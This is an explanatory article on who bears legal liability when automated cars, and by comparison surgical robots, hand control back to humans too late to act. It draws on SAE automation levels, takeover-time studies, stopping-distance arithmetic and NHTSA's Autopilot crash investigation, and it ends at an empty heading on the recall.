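# Liability when humans lack time to intervene in automated driving and robotic surgery

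## What is a handover of control, and what does the law usually ask of the person who receives it?

In a handover, control passes from an automated system to a person, whether the system alerts the person to take over or simply stops controlling. Nearly every car now on sale with automated steering depends on a driver who supervises the automation, or at least stays available, and steps in when it reaches its limits. A surgeon overseeing a robot that performs part of an operation can be in the same position. If the handover comes too late for anyone to act, courts, prosecutors and insurers still have to decide who is responsible for the harm.

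On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Interstate 70 in Indiana ran into the back of a fire engine whose crew was attending an earlier crash. Banner Graphic's *Fatal Tesla crash into fire truck was one year ago today* (2020) reports that the driver's wife died of her injuries and that, according to firefighters, he never braked. The police statement in Bloomberg's *NHTSA Probing Fatal Crash of Tesla and Fire Truck in Indiana* says the engine was in the left-hand lane with its emergency lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later listed this crash among sixteen similar ones involving Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control under a driver's supervision. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. The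 agency did not publish the timing for each crash. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds.

A car at motorway speed stops steering itself and hits a parked fire engine less than a second later. Formally, a human was in control at the moment of impact. The legal question is whether that person is liable for the crash and, if so, for which failing. It is almost physically impossible to avoid a fire engine in under a second, but watching the road during the seven seconds before that is an ordinary part of driving.

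### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

What a driver should have been doing in those seconds depends first on the kind of automation in use. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a worldwide association of vehicle engineers, provides the common vocabulary and sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels differ in who or what watches the road and who or what serves as the fallback. Watching the road includes recognising and responding to objects and events. The fallback must act when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

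| Level | What the system does while it is on | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous; at most warnings or brief emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives by itself in set conditions | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives by itself in set conditions and brings itself to safety | System | System |
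| 5 | The same, wherever a typical human driver could manage | System | System |

At Level 2, the car may hold its lane and following distance for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. SAE International expects that driver to supervise throughout and to perform the whole driving task "immediately" when needed. Regulators outside the United States take the same position. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval requirements for Level 2 systems, provides that the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle at all times.

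At Level 3, the system watches the road. The person may look away but must stay receptive to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. SAE International distinguishes being receptive from monitoring by comparing the request to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The person must also notice obvious mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. The system must make the request early enough for a proper response and keep driving for "at least several seconds" afterwards. SAE gives no exact time for either requirement. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder unaided, but Level 3 does not guarantee this ability.

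A Level 4 car may ask the person in the driving seat to take over, but it cannot depend on a response. If the motorway ends and that person is asleep, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The sleeper has not neglected any duty, because the user of a running Level 4 system is a passenger.

Two features of the scheme matter for blame. First, a level describes what the maker intended a feature to do, which no test can measure. Second, the person's role depends on the design and not on what the person can do at the time, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" in SAE International's terms. The label describes what is expected of the user but cannot show that anyone could have done it. SAE International calls the levels "technical rather than legal".

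Lawyers and regulators nevertheless use SAE International's levels of driving automation. In a commentary on the levels, the Eno Center for Transportation (2017) considered responsibility straightforward at Level 1, where the driver is responsible, and at Levels 4 and 5, where the driver has no duty to intervene. At Levels 2 and 3, it thought control became a "hot potato", passed to a person who may not be ready to take over. This criticism fits Level 2 better than Level 3 as SAE now defines it. Eno described a Level 3 system that gives a warning and immediately stops driving, whereas SAE's 2021 text requires the system to keep driving while the person prepares to take over.

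### Three events that all look like "the driver had control"

After a crash, a bare statement that the automation was off at impact can describe three quite different events.

In a requested handover, the system signals the person to resume driving and keeps control in the meantime. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop watching, calls this signal a transition demand. The demand may follow from an event known in advance, such as the exit from the motorway, or from one that is likely but unscheduled, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver does not respond, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

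A disengagement without warning gives the driver no such interval. SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 steering feature whose camera fails. The fault message appears just as the feature switches off, and the driver must steer immediately. The scheme does not forbid this at Level 1 or 2, since the driver is supposed to be watching already. A disengagement also counts as unwarned if the alert arrives together with the loss of control, because the driver gains no time to react. In a lawsuit over a fatal Florida crash in 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded as undisputed that Autopilot "aborted with an accompanying visual alert" about 1.65 seconds before the collision. The car did not indicate why Autopilot had aborted, and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone.

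In an override, the person acts first, by steering, braking or accelerating against the system. Part of the automation may keep working. In a fatal crash in Saratoga, California, in 2020, a Tesla driver pressed the accelerator while Autopilot was on, and the car eventually hit a pickup truck at about 110 mph, according to InsideEVs' *NTSB Drops Probe Into Fatal 2020 Crash Involving Tesla Model 3*.

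Drivers can also override a system without knowing it. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the closing analysis of its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by putting pressure on the wheel, while the cruise control kept holding the car's speed. In 43 of them, the crash followed within five seconds. These drivers had mechanically taken over the steering, but some of them probably believed the car was still steering. In May 2026 the British government proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction to Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

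### A timeline for the last seconds

Six points in time are enough to describe any of these events, although their order varies and some may be missing. The last column of the table applies them to a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018, when a Tesla on Autopilot struck a parked fire engine. The figures come from *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

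| Point | Meaning | Culver City, seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard visible | An attentive person could see the danger | 3 to 4 at the latest, when the vehicle ahead changed lanes |
| System detects it | The sensors register the danger | 0.49 |
| Takeover request | The system tells the person to resume control | None; a collision warning came at 0.49 |
| Disengagement | The system stops controlling | None; Autopilot was still on |
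| First human action | The person steers, brakes or does the equivalent | None |
| Impact | | 0, at about 31 mph |

Three intervals on this timeline matter most for the later arguments. The time budget runs from the takeover request until the system can no longer cope or a collision occurs. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) had volunteers in a driving simulator type a text message until an alarm sounded, which gave them a time budget of three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. Takeover time ends at the person's first action, but researchers measure it from either the request or the appearance of the hazard, so a figure means little without knowing which they used. The third interval is how long the hazard was visible before impact. At Culver City, the hazard was visible for at least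 three seconds, but the time budget was zero because the car never issued a takeover request.

A handover can prevent a collision only if the time budget covers both the takeover and the manoeuvre that follows. For braking, the time needed for the manoeuvre is simple to estimate. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds at its original speed. At 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second, this is 3.1 seconds if the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and 2 seconds in an emergency stop on a dry road at about 8 metres per second squared. United Nations rules treat a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it.

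A driver who receives control one second before reaching a stationary fire engine cannot stop in time. Even with a takeover time of zero and braking at the emergency rate, the car would hit it at nearly 50 mph. Swerving can take less room than braking, but the next lane must be empty and the driver must already know that it is. A driver who can see the fire engine eight seconds ahead has almost five seconds to notice it and can still stop with moderate braking.

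### What the law asks

Most claims against a driver rest on negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances and causing harm as a result. A driver who reads messages for ten seconds with a Level 2 system on, and runs into a stopped car, is negligent. The circumstances include the time available, so failing to stop within a second is not careless in itself. In that case, a claimant will usually have to point to something the driver did or failed to do earlier.

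At Level 2 that is seldom difficult, because the driver has a continuous duty to watch. Tesla's owner's manual, as quoted by the NTSB, told drivers using automatic steering to "always be prepared to take immediate action". At Level 3 it is harder for the claimant, because the system is designed to let the driver look away, and the driver only has to respond properly to a request to take over or to an obvious failure. The claimant must also prove causation. If an attentive driver would have hit the fire engine anyway, the inattention did not cause the collision, though it may have made the impact worse.

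A claim against the manufacturer may instead be based on a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design, rather than in how one unit was made, that makes it unreasonably dangerous. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the Tesla's driver, his family argued that the car should have had technology to track the driver's eyes, according to the news report *Tesla Denies Autopilot Caused Crash Into Fire Truck*. Tesla denied liability and later settled on confidential terms, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, so no jury ruled on the family's argument.

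A driver's misuse does not automatically defeat such a claim. In safety recalls, NHTSA takes the view that misuse need not rule out a defect, particularly if the design made the misuse foreseeable. How far this principle extends is contested. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the issue as an old question in product law about how far companies must go to make their products foolproof.

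Failure to warn is a separate ground for liability. It applies when a manufacturer does not tell users about a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they would not readily notice, such as that a car's cruise control may not react to stationary vehicles. Manufacturers respond by pointing to the warnings they gave. In the Florida case, Tesla said that it expects consumers to follow the warnings in the vehicle and the owner's manual (Fortune, 2025). But drivers may not read the manual. The Culver City driver told the NTSB that he had received his but had not read it.

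Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. If a steering motor leaves the factory with a cracked part and the car veers into a wall, the maker pays, however good its inspections were. Many legal systems apply strict liability to defective products generally. For design defects, however, it can be closer to negligence, because American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

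When several parties are at fault, the rule of comparative fault divides damages among them by percentage. If a jury values a pedestrian's injuries at $1 million and finds an inattentive driver 60% responsible and the carmaker 40%, their shares are $600,000 and $400,000. An injured driver who sues the carmaker has the award reduced by his or her own percentage of fault, and in many American states recovers nothing if that percentage exceeds half.

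All of this is civil law, in which an injured person seeks compensation and normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, often of something worse than ordinary carelessness. One crash can lead to both, as when a family sues the driver and the carmaker for damages while a prosecutor charges the driver with causing death by dangerous driving. When fault is shared, a civil court can assign the driver 60% of the blame, but a criminal court must convict or acquit. A badly designed handover helps the accused only if it casts doubt on an element of the offence or leads the judge to pass a lighter sentence.

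## How long does a person need to take back control of a car?

In experiments, drivers who receive an urgent alert to take over usually steer or brake within two to three seconds, though some take much longer. The car then needs more time to stop or change lanes, so most researchers recommend about 7 to 10 seconds of warning.

### From the alert to the first action

Suppose a driver is reading a phone at 70 mph, in a car that permits this, when a chime signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the driver's response into stages. The driver perceives the alert, understands it, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and steers or brakes. Researchers can time several points in this process, such as the first glance away from the phone and the moment the hands reach the wheel.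 Many studies measure take-over time from the alert until the wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel.

The stages overlap, and a driver's hands may reach the wheel before the driver has understood the scene, so hands on the wheel are weak evidence that the driver is ready to drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites evidence that the time needed to get hands and feet ready varies little between traffic situations and depends more on what the hands were doing. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the alert.

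At Level 2 there is often no alert. The driver has to notice the hazard and then decide that the car will not respond to it. If the car has braked for traffic all morning, a driver who sees a parked fire engine far ahead may well wait a moment to see whether the car brakes again.

### Why supervision dulls the supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial plants, explains why people are poor supervisors of machines. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the duty to step in when something goes wrong, but stepping in is hardest for someone who has only been watching.

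People who monitor an automated system lose attention before they lose skill. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where very little happened after about half an hour. Manual skill fades more slowly, through disuse, so an expert who has long been a monitor may handle the controls like a novice, overcorrecting and then having to undo it. Monitors also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing, but a monitor who must act quickly has to manage with minimal information. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

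Reliability makes these problems worse, because people who supervise a system that hardly ever fails get no practice and have little reason to watch. Bainbridge concluded that people have "an impossible task" when they must check the decisions of a computer that is there because it decides better than they do.

Driving researchers say that a driver without a clear picture of the road has lost situation awareness. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, describe this awareness as perceiving the elements of a scene, understanding them and predicting what they will do next. A driver who looks up from a phone can see a lorry at once but needs longer to judge whether it is about to pull out.

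Several findings suggest that Bainbridge's argument also applies to cars. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises earlier work in which drivers of automated cars reported about half the workload of manual driving. In another study it covers, they reacted to critical events much later than manual drivers, even with an audible request to take over. According to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trust automation more are more likely to watch the road less, and excessive trust can impair their response to an emergency. Researchers call this drop in attention "complacency".

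Drivers may also come to feel less responsible for what the car does, although their legal duty is unchanged. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) raises this concern and proposes an experiment with silent failures, in which a partly automated car heads for a collision with a neighbouring vehicle without warning the driver.

### What the experiments measured

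Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, about five times as many studies as the largest earlier review. The studies reported 520 mean or median takeover times, each for a particular condition, such as driving with or without a phone. These times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest conditions, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Because each figure is a mean or median for a group of drivers, individual times varied more widely.

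Some of the studies changed one condition and held the others constant. The table gives the average effect of each change on mean takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| A handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
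| A hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The driver's second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An audible or vibrating request, instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipated requests, and audible or vibrating requests each rest on five studies or fewer.

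Drivers with more time take longer to take over, because the time they take reflects motivation as well as ability. If nothing is pressing, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent scenarios, such as those with a collision no more than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 drivers were asked to resume control during normal motorway driving at 70 mph, either while monitoring the car or while reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the readers were slower and more variable. The slowest driver may have been able to respond sooner, since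 nothing on the road required it. But the result shows how long a request can go unanswered when a driver sees no reason to hurry, and a driver absorbed in a newspaper may not notice when there is one.

Handheld tasks slow drivers more than mental tasks do. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from listening tasks or mentally demanding ones after allowing for other factors. They advise against permitting handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. Azimi and colleagues, also using a simulator, found that the type of hazard affected control of the car more than conversation or a memory task did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres in response to pedestrians than to a stationary crash. Age made no consistent difference in the pooled studies, although several comparisons included drivers aged about 70.

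The averages probably underestimate in some respects how long drivers need. Most of the pooled studies tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers take over about a second faster the second time. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. Some experiments request a takeover very soon after the automation starts. Eriksson and Stanton did so after 30 to 45 seconds, which is too soon for the boredom that Bainbridge described to set in.

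Other evidence suggests that takeovers can be faster in real vehicles. All but five of the pooled studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers. These took 1.14 seconds on average, with manufacturer means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Two to three seconds is a reasonable estimate for an urgent takeover by a driver who has received a clear alert. It is less reliable for someone who has supervised an uneventful journey for an hour and receives no alert.

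### Adding the time to stop

The braking distance of *v*²/2*a* leaves out the distance *vt* that a car travelling at speed *v* covers during a takeover time *t*. If the car then brakes at a constant rate *a*, the driver can stop short of a stationary obstacle only if its distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

Dividing by the speed gives the same condition in terms of the time budget *T*, which here is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle without slowing down:

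*T* ≥ *t* + *v*/2*a*.

In this example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver regains control one second, or 30 metres, before an obstacle and brakes instantly, the car still hits it at √(*v*² − 2*ad*), or about 22 metres per second (49 mph). A driver who needs 3 seconds to take over travels 90 metres before braking and another 64 metres while braking. That driver needs 154 metres in total, or a time budget of 5.1 seconds at the initial speed.

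| Takeover time | Distance needed | Time budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 64 m | 2.1 s |
| 1 s | 94 m | 3.1 s |
| 3 s | 154 m | 5.1 s |
| 5 s | 214 m | 7.1 s |
| 8 s | 304 m | 10.1 s |
| 25.7 s | 835 m | 27.8 s |

At this speed and braking rate, no driver can stop for an obstacle less than 2.1 seconds away when control returns. Bainbridge drew a similar limit for industrial plants, where a failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, nobody should build the plant.

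A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so the time available to take control can be counted from when the hazard comes into view. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the hazard came into view an average of eight seconds before impact.

The same formulas apply to a slower vehicle ahead if it keeps a steady speed. In that case *v* is the difference between the two speeds and *d* is the gap.

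### Why the average misleads

Suppose an engineer sets the time budget at 5.1 seconds because the average driver takes over in 3. A driver who takes 3 seconds then stops just short of the obstacle, but one who takes 4 has only 34 metres left for braking and crashes severely, at about 20 metres per second (46 mph). Faster drivers do not offset this harm, because a driver who takes over in 2 seconds only stops farther from the obstacle.

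Takeover times are also skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. As an illustration, if the times followed a log-normal distribution, a standard shape for skewed data, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about four drivers in ten would take longer than the mean, one in five longer than 4 seconds, and one in a hundred longer than 8 seconds. For all but that slowest hundredth to be able to stop from 30 metres per second, the car would have to give about 10 seconds of warning, twice what the average driver needs. Even with that much warning, drivers would respond too late to stop in 10,000 of every million urgent requests.

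Average takeover times give some information about the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in a condition and the spread of times in that condition. But they note that crashes may come from far more extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that they cannot establish a safe time budget from their data. Neville Stanton, quoted by the University of Southampton, said the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times.

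If drivers take 3 seconds on average to take back control, a driver who took 4 was not necessarily careless, since many attentive people would have taken as long.

### How much warning is enough?

Early reviews, as Zhang and colleagues summarise them, settled on time budgets of 7 to 10 seconds. Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed 11 studies in 2015 and considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2017 and considered 10 seconds adequate, but noted that the driver's state and the traffic also matter. At 30 metres per second, budgets of 7 and 10 seconds allow takeover times of just under 5 and 8 seconds respectively.

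Later experiments have not narrowed the range. Liang and colleagues' review lists recommended time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. The figures therefore partly reflect what the researchers chose to test, and some might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them. Speed also matters. One study in the review found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

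If a car asks its driver to take over very early, the driver may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Beyond a certain point, extra time also brings little gain in safety. One experimental study gave drivers up to 60 seconds to take over but recommended 10.

Carmakers and regulators have mostly used fixed times. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take back control, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). UN Regulation No. 157 also normally makes a car wait 10 seconds before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time to the driver and the situation instead.

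In one simulator study, 57 people did a memory task while their car drove itself on a motorway at 100 km/h. The car signalled them to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a crash blocking their lane. Each person did this nine times, in light to heavier traffic. Everyone avoided the crash, but most wanted more time. Drivers braked harder and felt at greater risk in heavier traffic.

Liang and colleagues divided each time budget into the takeover time and a buffer, which is the time left after the driver's first deliberate action. Drivers performed better and felt safer with longer buffers, but the benefits levelled off at 5 or 6 seconds. They propose setting the time budget by adding 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if it is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to take over in 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds of warning, and one predicted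 to take 6 seconds would get 11.3.

This rule's average error in matching the times drivers said they preferred was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. Nobody in the experiment drove with it, so its effect on safety is unknown. The car must also recognise the hazard some ten seconds ahead, or about 300 metres away at 30 metres per second. Liang and colleagues exclude sudden events, such as another car cutting in, because the car must then issue a takeover request or act at once. In the Culver City crash, the Tesla's sensors registered the fire engine half a second before impact, so no rule for setting the warning time could have helped its driver.

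### What happens after the driver acts

The stopping formula assumes the driver brakes fully and accurately from the first moment, but people who have just resumed control may not manage this.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues, in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested how 22 drivers steered on a track after a handover. Kubota (2016) describes the procedure in Stanford News. In each run, the drivers steered for 15 seconds along a straight and through a lane change, and then the car drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that a small movement of the wheel turned the car much more sharply, as it would at higher speed. They warned the drivers and let them try the new steering on the straight, but the drivers still steered quite differently from before and visibly wobbled the wheel.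 After ten runs, the researchers restored the normal steering, and drivers who had adapted to the change turned the wheel too little.

None of the drivers missed the lane change, the change in steering was drastic, and the research car was unlike any on sale. The study measured how well drivers controlled the car but did not time the takeover. Still, the overcorrection resembles what Bainbridge expected of out-of-practice plant operators, and it appeared even though the drivers knew what was coming, so a driver who responds promptly may still steer inaccurately.

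*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 41 young adults made 1,312 takeovers at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds of warning before roadworks that blocked their lane. The published figures imply that about 350 of these takeovers, more than a quarter, ended in a collision. Liang and colleagues' experiment had no collisions at the same speed with 7 seconds of warning. Sun and colleagues included shorter warnings, and their drivers had to merge into slower traffic, so a warning that is long enough in one situation may be too short in another.

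Most of this evidence comes from simulators, but for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. The recordings came from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can either drive a car or log what the factory system does. Volunteers contributed many of the drives, so the sample may not represent ordinary motorists. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, and left out those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light.

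Among takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began before the system disengaged. In many of these cases the driver's own action probably caused the disengagement, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and braking commonly switches such systems off. The figure therefore doesn't show that most drivers were alert enough to act before the system disengaged on its own. The recordings also can't be used to measure takeover times, because most of the drivers were not responding to a request to take over.

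Wang and Zhou examined what happened after disengagement using the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The typical conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

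A driver can be braking hard enough to avoid a collision even while the time to collision is falling. With a gap *d* and a closing speed *v*, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than *v*²/*d*, but sustaining half that rate is enough to avoid a collision. If the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, steady braking at 1.5 metres per second squared prevents the crash, although the time to collision keeps falling at first.

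Some of the recorded cases were much closer to a crash. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these rapid approaches, the time to collision dropped below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. The recordings don't show why. Even when these drivers braked hard, the gap could keep shrinking after the automation switched off.

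## What do crash investigations show about the last seconds?

In most of the frontal crashes that American investigators have reconstructed in detail, the hazard was visible for several seconds, but the driver reacted in the last second or not at all. Autopilot sometimes disengaged just before impact, when braking could no longer prevent the collision.

### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes and roadworks

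NHTSA opened its investigation, PE21-020, in August 2021, after eleven reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier incident. It later dropped one of these crashes, in which the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. Some of the six involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a cushion to protect road crews. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which is the second and deeper stage of a defect investigation.

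All sixteen crashes happened on motorways or similar roads. NHTSA found that the forward collision warning came on immediately before impact in most of them, and that automatic emergency braking then activated in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, although in the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds.

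Eleven of the cars had recorded what their drivers did. None of these drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although every car had detected hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no reminder to pay attention before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use. NHTSA also wrote that only two drivers had received a reminder in the last five minutes. That does not quite match the first count, but reminders were rare by both counts. Most of the drivers were apparently complying with Tesla's system for keeping them engaged but still did not react to what was ahead.

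NHTSA found similar behaviour away from emergency scenes. It examined 191 other Tesla crashes and set aside 85, mostly because of outside factors such as another vehicle's actions, or because there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver did not intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of these the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second.

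### How long the hazard was visible

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use before closing the investigation in April 2024. It relied on video, data logs and the cars' event recorders for 446 of them. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 crashes for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use, and sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost traction on a wet or otherwise slippery road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

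For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The last column of the table is calculated from the stopping formula, assuming a stationary obstacle, a speed of 67 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared. Actual speeds and road conditions varied.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Could a driver stop from 67 mph? |
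|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 (17%) | Yes, even after a delay of nearly 8 s |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 (37%) | Yes, if braking starts within about 3 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 (39%) | Sometimes, with a quick reaction |
| Under 2 s | 8 (7%) | No |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, which is normally enough for someone already watching the road. The 42 crashes in which it was visible for two to five seconds are harder to judge. A driver who brakes one second after a hazard appears can stop from 67 mph only if the hazard was visible for at least 3.1 seconds.

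NHTSA said an attentive driver would have had time to "avoid or mitigate" all 211 frontal crashes. It had measured that time for only about half of them, and in some of those the driver could probably only have mitigated the crash. Slowing down can still make a large difference. If the driver has two seconds of visibility and takes one second to react, a car travelling at 67 mph would hit the obstacle at about 49 mph, with roughly half the energy.

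In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

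### No time, or no attention

A lawyer defending one of these drivers would stress that the system disengaged less than a second before the crash, too late for anyone to take over. That is accurate, and in the eight fastest crashes the driver may not have had enough time even before the disengagement. A lawyer for the manufacturer would reply that the driver had a duty to watch, had time to brake and did nothing, so the late disengagement made little difference.

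The timing measurements favour the manufacturer in at least 59 of the 109 crashes, but they do not explain why so many drivers who satisfied the car's checks did not act in those seconds. NHTSA attributed this inaction largely to Autopilot's design. It compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with permissive automation.

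Tesla's Autopilot resisted a driver who tried to adjust the steering by hand, and it switched off the automatic steering if the driver persisted. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-centring on their own. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much, and criticised Tesla for using it when other makers used words such as "assist".

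NHTSA studied crashes, so its figures exclude every case in which a driver noticed the danger and braked in time. They cannot show how often supervision fails, or whether the same drivers would have crashed less without Autopilot. The agency also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data automatically from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021 involved airbags. The "attentive driver" in the analysis is hypothetical, and a real one may first wait to see whether the car brakes.

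### When the car leaves its lane

The slippery-road crashes fit the argument about insufficient time better than the frontal ones. NHTSA found that once the car lost its grip, it generally left its lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. Any failing by the driver probably came earlier, in using Autopilot on a wet road despite Tesla's recommendations, though the car had allowed the driver to use it there.

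When drivers accidentally overrode the automated steering, cruise control stayed on, so they could not tell from the car's speed that anything had changed. NHTSA studied in detail 55 crashes that followed such an override, most of them within five seconds, and identified another 56 from the later reports.

Mode confusion is engineers' term for a driver's mistake about what the automation is doing. The driver may not notice the mistake until the car leaves its lane, and by then much of the few seconds available to intervene may be gone. A driver who crashes this way could have avoided it by watching the road, but the design made the error easy to make and hard to notice.

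### The defect finding and the recall

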